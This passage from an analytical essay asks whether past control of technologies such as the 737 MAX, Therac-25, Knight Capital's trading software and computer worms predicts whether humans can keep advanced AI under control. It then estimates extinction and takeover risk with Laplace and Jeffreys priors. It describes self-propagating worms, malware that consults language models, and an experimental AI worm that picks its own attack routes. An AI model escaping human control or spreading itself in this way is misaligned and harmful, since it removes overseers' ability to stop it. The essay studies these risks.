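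Downer argues that engineers learned to make one kind of machine extremely safe, and that someone building a very different machine would have to start almost from the beginning. His example is Concorde, which had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a very high rate for an airliner. One crash is weak evidence, since an aircraft with a true rate of one in 2 million flights could have had the same record by chance. But his main argument doesn't depend on Concorde. If he is right, people's success in making airliners safe gives little reason to expect that they will make other complex systems safe.

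### The Boeing 737 MAX

By Downer's standard the 737 MAX was hardly a new aircraft, since it was the twelfth variation on a jet that the FAA first certified in 1967. But Boeing had given it larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down whenever a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing did not tell airlines or pilots that MCAS existed.

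On 28 October 2018, one sensor on a Lion Air MAX was wrong by 21 degrees, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew didn't understand what was happening. A third pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit, and the Anchorage Daily News (2019) describes his help as crucial. The crew flipped two switches that disconnect the motor that moves the tail (NTSB), then adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about several warnings.

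The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same bad sensor. Each time the captain used the motor to bring the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. He corrected it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. Thirteen minutes after take-off the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual requiring pilots to use the switches if the tail moves on its own (*Joint Authorities Technical Review*, 2019). In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a proper fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency still let it fly while Boeing rewrote the software.

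On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, which brought the total to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and pushes only once each time the wing angle gets too steep, and pilots can overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

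The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Indonesia's investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, poor training and bad maintenance. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, is harder on Boeing and the FAA. It faults Boeing for wrong assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. Both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that the regulations are flawed if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months.

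The pilots on the two fatal flights fully lost control. The aircraft acted against their intentions, and they could not stop it in time. The crew of the 28 October flight avoided this only because, with help, they found the right switches. An off switch gives people little control if they don't know about it, or if, as on the Ethiopian flight, using it leaves them with a task they can't physically do. Regulators, however, kept control of the MAX throughout. They could have grounded it after the first crash but chose not to, and once they gave the order, nothing about the aircraft made it hard to carry out.

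MCAS undid what the pilots did because it was following a fixed rule. Unlike an opponent, it did not search for another way to get the nose down after a crew had disconnected the motor.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of another Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon. Nobody died, but in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer finds the incident ominous because a simple, preventable mistake in manufacturing or maintenance caused it. Aviation's long experience should have made such mistakes very rare, so the industry may be getting worse at using what it knows.

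### Bhopal

A chemical plant can fail as suddenly as an airliner, and many of the people killed may never have set foot in it. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid. The water set off a runaway reaction, and a cloud of gas spread over the crowded districts nearby while people slept. Managers had turned off the tank's refrigeration. A flare tower that should have burned escaping gas was out of service, and a device for neutralising the gas could not handle so much.

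The first official count was 2,259 deaths. The Indian government later put the figure at 5,295 for compensation purposes, while Amnesty International estimates that 7,000 to 10,000 people died within three days and another 15,000 over the following two decades. The highest estimates include people who died years later of damaged lungs and other illnesses, which doctors often can't trace to the gas with certainty. The cause is also disputed. Union Carbide says an angry worker put the water in on purpose, while its critics blame careless cleaning of the pipes.

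Governments tightened their rules after Bhopal, but the chemical industry has never learned from accidents as systematically as the airlines. In 1990 the US Congress created a Chemical Safety Board modelled on the NTSB and told it to make companies report accidental releases. The board did not issue that rule until 2020, after a court ordered it to. Some lessons have not been learned at all. Explosions of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, killed more than 500 people at Oppau in Germany in 1921, about 580 at Texas City in 1947, and more than 200 in Beirut in 2020, where it had been badly stored.

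### Lead, CFCs and PFAS

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In October 1922, before the first sale, a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that lead from exhausts could be a serious menace to health. Five refinery workers in New Jersey died of lead poisoning in 1924. A government committee concluded in 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research, most of which the industry paid for over the next four decades. American regulators first ordered cuts in the lead content of petrol in 1973, about 51 years after the first warning. The rules worked quickly, and the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The US banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell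 it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safer replacements for refrigerants that could poison a household or catch fire. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty took effect in 1989, and rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996. The ozone layer is recovering, though recovery over Antarctica will probably take until the 2060s.

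Regulators acted much sooner on CFCs than on lead, partly because manufacturers expected substitutes and partly because British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Their ground instruments and American satellites had both recorded low ozone, but software had marked the satellite readings as probable errors.

PFAS are a family of thousands of chemicals that make pans non-stick and jackets waterproof. They last so long in the environment that people call them "forever chemicals". Their makers, 3M and DuPont, had seen signs of harm in laboratory animals by the 1960s, and 3M was finding the chemicals in its workers' blood in the 1970s. In 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making one of the main types. The United States set its first national limits for six PFAS in drinking water in 2024, and a year later announced plans to keep only the limits for the two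 best-known.

In all three cases, people directed the technology. Factories made what their managers ordered, and governments could stop production once they decided to. The cases therefore support step 2 but undermine step 5, the claim that the outcome will be good.

### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are a clear case of misuse. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. During the Second World War, the SS murdered about 1.1 million people at Auschwitz, most of them with the pesticide Zyklon B. Iraq's air force killed up to 5,000 Kurds at Halabja in 1988.

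Governments have since destroyed most of their chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and nearly every country has joined. On 7 July 2023, American workers in Kentucky destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes that members had declared, 16 years after the treaty's original deadline. This was an impressive example of deliberate control, but inspectors could only oversee the destruction of weapons that governments admitted to having. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators held its government responsible for a 2017 sarin attack.

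### When trial and error works

Aviation became safe through trial and error, which depended on conditions that the chemical cases often lacked. One was that failures were local. When a Comet crashed, everyone outside it was unharmed, and investigators could compare it with Comets that were still intact. The Bhopal disaster, terrible as it was, was also local, but CFCs damaged the planet's only ozone layer.

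Failures also have to be visible before people can bring a technology under control. People usually learn within hours that an airliner has crashed, and roughly where. Lead gradually harmed almost everybody, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. The geochemist Clair Patterson had to measure lead in old polar ice to find out how much was natural.

Learning from a failure also requires surviving it. No air crash has threatened a whole society, but with CFCs people were partly lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. He argued that if industry had happened to build its refrigerants around bromine, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew to look for one.

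Finally, the cause of harm has to stay the same while people study it, and critics of the argument doubt that AI systems would. The Comet's metal cracked in the test tank just as it had in the air. PFAS have been harder to control because when regulators restrict one, manufacturers can switch to a similar chemical that has been studied less. People who mean harm are harder still to control because they can exploit safeguards. After hijackers flew airliners into buildings in September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that nobody could force open from outside. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

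## Has software stayed under human direction?

Programs fail every day, and most failures end when somebody restarts the machine. For step 2 of the argument, it matters more whether operators can stop a program that is doing something they never intended. That depends largely on where the program is running. If it is running only on machines the operators own or can reach, they can switch those machines off once they understand the problem. But self-propagating programs can make and spread copies of themselves without further human action. Within hours, such a program may be running on thousands of machines that belong to strangers, which its author cannot switch off.

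Operators have generally regained control of malfunctioning programs that stayed on the machines where they were installed, though sometimes too late to prevent deaths or huge losses. People have had much less success controlling programs that spread by themselves. The makers of several such programs lost control of them completely, and a few of the programs were still infecting computers more than a decade later.

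### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

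The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper ones, it made X-rays by firing a beam about 100 times as strong at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient got far too much radiation. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent that. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

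On 21 March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed, and changed it to "e" for electrons. She finished within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, so the software registered only part of the change. The turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second instead of the intended 180. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose far below the one she had ordered. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused. The patient was getting up to fetch help when the beam came on again, but she could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident,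 the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within a month.

Any of the hospitals could have switched off its Therac-25 at any time, but they mostly carried on because AECL told them an overdose was impossible. In February 1986, AECL assured a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have caused a patient's burns and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although a patient in Ontario had suffered a suspected overdose seven months earlier. After the second accident in Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator repeated her keystrokes until he could produce the malfunction at will. AECL's first remedy was to have hospitals pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts.

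That did not correct a different software error, which caused the sixth overdose, at Yakima in January 1987. The following month, American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and AECL had to add hardware safeguards. Three of the six patients had died from the overdoses or related complications.

The software error behind the Tyler deaths was also in the older Therac-20. A physicist at the University of Chicago found it there because new students kept blowing the machine's fuses by editing the settings in odd ways. Nobody was hurt, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) concludes that people cannot judge software safe without examining the machine it controls. She also writes that similar radiation overdoses continued over the next thirty years. She adds that in every software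 accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used a probability calculation to argue beforehand that it couldn't happen. AECL's own analysis of the Therac-25, which left out programming errors, had put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The Therac-25 harmed patients one at a time over nineteen months, but trading software can do its damage before anyone has diagnosed the fault. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012, one of its technicians installed new code on the eight servers that sent orders to the market but missed one of them.

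According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but had never deleted it, and it was still on the eighth server. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. As a result, when the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began sending orders without checking whether the customers' orders had already been filled. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

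Senior staff at Knight saw the positions building up from the start, but they had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, and nothing disconnected it automatically. They tried to repair it while it was trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function as well. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and noted that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, but nobody had acted on them.

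The Knight incident was a loss of control, even though staff could have cut the connection at any moment and eventually stopped the trading themselves. Loss of control means that operators can't *promptly* stop a system, and how quickly they must act depends on how fast it does harm. Knight's staff took 45 minutes, which was far too long for a trading system.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' Windows computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent them a small update to help detect new kinds of attack. The update instructed the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the twenty-first, Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier tests had missed the mismatch partly because they accepted any value in the last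 field.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed again whenever they started, and technicians had to delete the bad file by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million devices. They were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but a large share belonged to organisations that run critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses for Fortune 500 companies, including all the airlines among them. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers with CrowdStrike's software online was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

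Before the accident, CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, beginning with its own staff, but it did not do this for updates of this kind, which it classed as data rather than code. It now releases both in stages. The accident shows how much harm a fault can do when one company can reach millions of machines at once. But the faulty file could not copy itself, so no more machines were affected once CrowdStrike stopped sending it.

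### How a worm grows

A worm is a program that spreads across a network. It gets into a computer through a flaw or with a stolen password, copies itself there and runs the copy, which then does the same to other computers.

Early growth is exponential because each copy makes more copies. Suppose each copy infects new machines at an average rate of *r* per second. *N* copies then cause *rN* new infections per second. Starting from one copy, the number after *t* seconds is e^(*rt*), which doubles every 0.693/*r* seconds. A virus spreads the same way through a population that has never been exposed to it.

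Slammer, the fastest worm of its time, appeared on 25 January 2003 and infected computers running certain Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports an initial doubling time of 8.5 seconds. That makes *r* about 0.082 per second, so each copy was infecting a new machine roughly every 12 seconds. At that pace, a single copy would lead to about 130 infected machines after one minute and nearly 18,000 after two. Reaching 75,000, the paper's minimum count of victims, would take 16.2 doublings, or 2 minutes and 18 seconds.

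Slammer's growth had to slow, because ten minutes of unchecked doubling would have infected more than 10²¹ machines. The worm picked addresses at random, and as it spread, more and more of them belonged to machines it had already infected. If nothing else had slowed it, Slammer would have infected 90% of 75,000 vulnerable machines in under three minutes. Moore and colleagues found that it passed 90% within ten minutes. The difference is partly because the worm's own traffic clogged the networks it was spreading through.

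The Slammer worm spread so fast that people had very little time to respond. Stopping it one minute after its release would have left about 130 machines to clean, and waiting another minute would have multiplied that number by more than 130. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, describes the human response as ineffective. Network operators later blocked the traffic the worm used. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but it soon came back if the owner hadn't installed a fix that Microsoft had released six months before the outbreak.

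Traffic from the Slammer worm put cash machines out of action and delayed flights, even though the worm contained no instructions to destroy anything. At the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, the worm disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, but the reactor happened to be shut down already.

### Worms that escaped their makers

Nobody has established who wrote Slammer or what they wanted, but the Morris worm's author and purpose are known. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to show how poor security was on the early internet. He did not intend it to damage anything, and he tried to limit its growth by making it check whether a machine was already running a copy. Morris realised that administrators could keep the worm out by faking a positive result, so he made it install itself one time in seven regardless of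 the result.

Morris had badly misjudged how often copies would reach the same machine, and they piled up until computers slowed drastically or crashed. A friend helped him send out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and circulated fixes, and it was mostly gone within days. Muffett repeats the usual estimate, in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, that the worm disabled up to 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected. According to Morris's friend Paul Graham, that figure began as a guess.

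This is as clear a loss of control as the Chernobyl explosion, though far less harmful. The program did things its author did not intend, and he could not stop it, even though he had written every line and knew how to kill it.

Stuxnet's makers were much more careful. Researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the American and Israeli governments, which have never confirmed this. It was built to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium, and outside analysts think it may have broken about 1,000 of them. But it spread far beyond Natanz. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 40% of them outside Iran. The oil company Chevron later said it had found Stuxnet on its network.

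Those other infections did little harm, because the destructive part ran only where it detected the particular industrial equipment used at Natanz. The worm also stopped spreading in June 2012, on an end date its makers had set. Their failure to contain it still exposed the operation and gave other attackers a working example to study.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. Estimates for January 2009 range from 9 million to 15 million infected computers. Every day, each copy generated a list of web addresses and checked them for new orders, so its makers could direct all the copies by registering one address. A group of security companies, researchers and internet registries worked out the lists in advance and took the addresses first. The makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the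 group got registries in around a hundred countries to block those too. The makers used some of the machines to send spam and sell fake security software, but never mounted the huge attack that many had feared.

Defenders largely cut the Conficker worm off from its makers but did not remove it, and many copies kept spreading with nobody directing them.

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through hijacked updates for an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. The American and British governments blame Russian military intelligence. It looked like ransomware, which scrambles files until the owner pays, but victims had no working way to recover their files. It spread through the internal networks of companies with offices in Ukraine to their computers around the world. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and it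 recovered a vital part of its network only because a power cut in Ghana had kept one machine offline. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya even hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. It is unclear whether its makers minded the damage abroad, so part of this may be misuse rather than loss of control.

The outbreak was short because NotPetya wrecked the computers it ran on, usually within about an hour, which stopped them from infecting others. By then, it had often spread to every machine it could reach on a company's network.

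In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of reusable pieces of code called packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole login details from the developer's computer and used them to publish infected versions of other packages that the developer maintained. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, which briefly included some from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency, put the count at over 500. The number was still rising when the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) came out on 29 September. The US government had set up that centre after the Morris worm to help people respond to similar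 incidents.

According to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*, the outbreak ended after the infected packages were removed and npm tightened its rules for publishing new packages. Having one central library made this much easier than cleaning up millions of privately owned computers. But a second version appeared that November and infected hundreds more packages.

### Why the defenders caught up

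The Morris worm escaped human control without having any desires. A program that copies itself can escape simply because its author misjudges how it will spread or doesn't care. The worms therefore weaken a common reply to worries about AI, that a program without desires of its own has no reason to escape.

They also show how well people can recover when defenders have time to study a program that cannot plan around them. In May 2017, for example, WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact a certain web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the address for a few dollars so that he could track the worm, and unknowingly stopped most of the outbreak. The copies already in circulation had no way to adapt by skipping the check.

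Worms changed in response to defences only when people changed them. Conficker's makers wrote new versions after defenders blocked their addresses, and Shai-Hulud came back in a revised form. Between releases the program stayed the same, so a fix that worked on one copy worked on all of them. In this respect worms were easier to study than the PFAS chemicals that manufacturers kept replacing with close relatives.

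Complete removal has been rare, however. A 2019 estimate was that Conficker still infected about 500,000 computers, more than ten years after Microsoft released the fix. Security companies were still detecting Slammer in late 2016, and WannaCry kept circulating for years because some copies could not reach the address that switched them off. These worms survived on old machines that nobody updated. The Morris worm did die out, but it could not spread today anyway, because the kinds of computer it could infect are obsolete.

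The limited harm was partly luck. Slammer spread extremely fast and reached most of its targets before anyone could have responded, but it carried no destructive payload. NotPetya did carry one, but it spread mainly inside company networks. Nothing in the technology prevented somebody from combining Slammer's speed with NotPetya's payload. The record therefore shows only that societies can recover from the worms that people actually released.

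### Malware that uses language models

Since at least 2025, researchers have reported malicious software that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to make some of its choices. CLOSEDQUORUM, reported in September 2026, queries four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini) before selecting its next action. It can keep running if one of the services fails, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). An attacker no longer has to write every response in advance. But where the models run on other companies' computers, those companies can refuse the malware's requests if they recognise them, much as defenders took over the addresses that Conficker's copies used.

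A worm with its own model would not have that weakness. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the security company CleverHans built an experimental one. *Savarankiškai „mąstantis“ virusas* (Lrytas, 2026), a Lithuanian news report, says the worm combines a locally running language model with software that can survey a network, weigh routes of attack and decide how to get into the next machine without human help. It can adapt to unfamiliar networks, whereas Slammer depended on a single flaw. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that the worm learns as it spreads and that its makers think the prototype could help the world prepare for such threats.

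Closing one flaw stopped Slammer for good on any machine where the owner did it, but a worm that can choose among many flaws may use another. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026), another article on the experiment, expresses this worry in its title. Page also found experts who saw no reason to panic. A prototype in an experiment is weak evidence of what would happen on the open internet, where defenders would be working against it. A worm that has to move a language model around, or find machines able to run one, should also spread more slowly and be easier to notice. Slammer was 376 bytes long, shorter than many emails, while a capable model takes up gigabytes and runs badly on most office computers.

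Even so, this prototype comes close to a goal-directed system, one that chooses actions for their expected results and changes them when it meets obstacles. With the earlier worms, people had to write a new version to make such changes.

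## How much does a record without catastrophe prove?

No technology has ended humanity, although several have gone badly wrong. This record is some evidence that the next technology won't end humanity either, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many past technologies could have done so. Similarly, ten safe crossings of a road are weaker evidence that it is safe than ten thousand would be.

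### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

A technology can have some chance of causing a catastrophe even if no earlier one has. If people have introduced *n* dangerous technologies and none has caused a catastrophe, the simplest estimate of the chance that the next one will is 0/*n*, or zero. This estimate is unreliable when *n* is small, because the same reasoning implies that a driver who gets home safely on her first day will never crash.

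The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better rule in the eighteenth century. Let *p* be the unknown chance that a technology of this kind causes a catastrophe. Laplace's method starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the cases are independent, the chance of *n* safe outcomes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a clean record is strong evidence against large values of *p* but very weak evidence against small ones. Averaging the values of *p*, each weighted by that chance, gives 1/(*n* + 2) as the probability that the next case is a catastrophe. This is the share of catastrophes in the record after adding two imaginary cases, one catastrophe and one safe outcome.

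The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting point, now called the Jeffreys prior, or Beta(0.5, 0.5). It gives extra weight to values of *p* near 0 and near 1, so it suits someone who thinks such technologies are probably either nearly always safe or nearly always deadly. It has the same effect as adding half a catastrophe and half a safe outcome to the record, so the estimate becomes 0.5/(*n* + 1).

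We can also ask, without choosing a starting point, how high *p* could be before a clean record became very surprising. If "very surprising" means a 1% chance, then (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.01, so *p* = 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*).

After ten technologies without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1/12, or 8.3%, for the chance that the next one ends in catastrophe. The Jeffreys prior gives 1/22, or 4.5%. The 1% test instead gives an upper limit of 37%, because if technologies of this kind ended in catastrophe 37% of the time, ten in a row would be safe about 1% of the time.

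| Cases without a catastrophe | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior | Limit from the 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 99% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 37% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Laplace's estimate is nearly twice Jeffreys's at *n* = 10, and we can't use the record to choose between them, because when nothing has gone wrong the numerator comes entirely from the starting assumption. Someone who began by assuming a 1% chance of catastrophe, weighted as one case (0.01 of a catastrophe and 0.99 of a safe outcome), would get 0.01/11, or about 0.09%, from the same ten cases.

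Showing that a risk is very small takes a very long record. The Pentagon's limit on the chance of a nuclear detonation in any given accident was one in a million. To rule out a higher rate at the 1% significance level, the armed forces would need about 4.6 million accidents without a detonation.

### Which inventions count

Freitas-Groff (2023) applied the Jeffreys prior to the history of invention in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, describing the exercise as rough and non-academic. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which it seemed possible to tell a story ending in something like extinction. Counting distinct categories of threatening invention gave a 4.5% chance that a new one would cause extinction within ten years, while counting each invention separately gave 0.5%. Freitas-Groff also used the share of today's emerging technologies that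 come with plausible claims of extinction risk to estimate how many past inventions would have seemed as threatening, and that count gave 5.9%.

Working backwards through the formula from these figures gives about 10 categories, about 91 single inventions, and between seven and eight inventions on the last count. For these counts, the 1% test gives limits of 37%, 5% and 46%. Over fifty years instead of ten, the three estimates rise slightly, to 5.0%, 0.6% and 6.3%, presumably because fewer inventions have been around for fifty years.

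The same history gives estimates that differ about ninefold, and the two main estimates differ only in what they count as a case. They are roughly consistent, because a category contains about nine inventions on average. If each invention had a 0.54% chance of ending humanity, nine together would have a chance of about 4.8%, which is close to the figure for a category. Anyone who uses these estimates therefore has to decide whether advanced AI is one invention or a whole category. A category seems the better match, because companies keep releasing new and more capable AI systems. The lower figure would then apply to each new system, and the risk would add up.

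Freitas-Groff expects even the 4.5% estimate to be too high, because the method starts from a 50% chance of extinction and ignores everything else we know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. This criticism is fair, and it means that much of the case for a lower number has to come from evidence other than the record of inventions.

All these figures concern extinction, so they don't directly measure the chance of losing control, which has already happened with reactors, airliners and computer worms. When *k* out of *n* past cases went wrong, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one will at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If four technologies out of ten had suffered at least one serious loss of control, the chance for the next one would be 5/12, or 42%. Most of those failures would be local ones like Knight Capital's, so the chance of a disaster would be lower.

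We can't infer the risk of losing control from the risk of extinction, or the reverse. A nuclear war could kill most of humanity even if every missile did what its operators intended, and AI systems could permanently escape human control without killing anyone. Freitas-Groff estimates takeover separately, measuring it as the share of current human resources that superhuman AI would control, and gets starting estimates from 5% to 60%. But takeover in this sense could leave people better off. Step 4 of the argument from past technologies is about human direction, so a record without extinction supports it only indirectly.

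### Are the cases independent and alike?

The formulas treat each technology as a separate trial, but technologies can be related. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power, for example, rely on the same physics, and some governments run both. Related cases provide less evidence than independent ones. Ten neighbouring houses that have stayed dry for a year are weaker evidence about flood risk than ten dry houses in different valleys, because one wet winter would flood all the neighbours. If every safe outcome had a single common cause, the record might be worth little more than one case, for which Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of catastrophe in the next. It would then matter a great deal whether that cause was people's skill at control or the machines' lack of goals of their own.

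Hindsight also affects the count, because inventions that did no great harm may no longer look as if they ever could have. Leaving them out makes *n* smaller and the estimated risk higher. An optimist can make the opposite mistake by counting everything that ever frightened anybody. A list of 300 such scares would lower Laplace's estimate to about 0.3%, but most of them were never real tests. A bronze sword could not have killed everyone, so humanity's survival after its invention shouldn't add to *n*.

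If we count only technologies that might physically have ended humanity, the list may be very short: nuclear weapons, perhaps engineered germs, and one or two others. For three cases without extinction, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the next such technology causes it, and the Jeffreys prior gives 12.5%. These estimates are high because three cases are very little evidence, so they don't show that such technologies actually carry a one-in-five chance of extinction.

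The formulas also assume exchangeability, meaning that past and future cases are alike enough for the frequency in one to estimate the frequency in the other. Shuffling the order of the cases should therefore make no difference. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post about the complaint that doomsday prophets have always been wrong, suggests why order might matter. It credits the AI researcher Connor Leahy with the idea that each technology has a "blast radius". People could do more damage with swords than with clubs, still more with gunpowder, and enough with nuclear weapons to destroy many cities. If the largest possible accident keeps growing, a long run of survivable accidents is poor evidence about whether the next one will be survivable.

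People have become better at preventing accidents too. Airliners are far larger than they were in 1959 and crash far less often per flight. Technology's growing power raises the risk while people's growing skill lowers it, and we can't use a formula that ignores the order of events to work out which has grown faster.

The record also reflects how people responded to warnings. In a passage contributed to *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo argued that several disasters predicted with the support of many experts, including ozone loss and nuclear war, were real threats that people acted to avert. Petillo listed the cases from memory, and it is far from clear that any of them would have caused extinction. But ozone loss does fit the argument, since governments limited CFCs after chemists warned about them. To the extent that past technologies turned out safely because people worked to make them safe,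 the record supports a forecast about AI only if people do similar work again.

### Choosing the reference class

An insurer estimating a driver's risk can group him with people of the same age, home area or job. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding which past cases to use the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that every main interpretation of probability has its own version of this problem, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, although people usually associate it only with defining probability as a frequency. So a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of disaster still faces the problem, even if he says the number only expresses his own degree of belief.

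Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works for car insurance, because even a narrow class, such as young drivers with speeding tickets, contains thousands of cases. The narrowest class for advanced AI contains only advanced AI, and there are no statistics on its long-term outcomes. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a class for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case.

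Freitas-Groff's averages for five reference classes show how much the choice of class matters. The figures cover fifty years, except the one for consumer products, which is the chance of a serious defect.

| Reference class for superhuman AI | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent or capable species | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions of the past | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | 2.3% |
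| AI systems to date | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Even within one row, small changes in the class have large effects. About half the species of very large animals died out after humans arrived, which would suggest a 50% risk if we compare AI with humans. But Freitas-Groff knew of no such extinctions caused by other great apes. Dividing the same 50% by the eight living species of great ape gives about 6%, and dividing it by the 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

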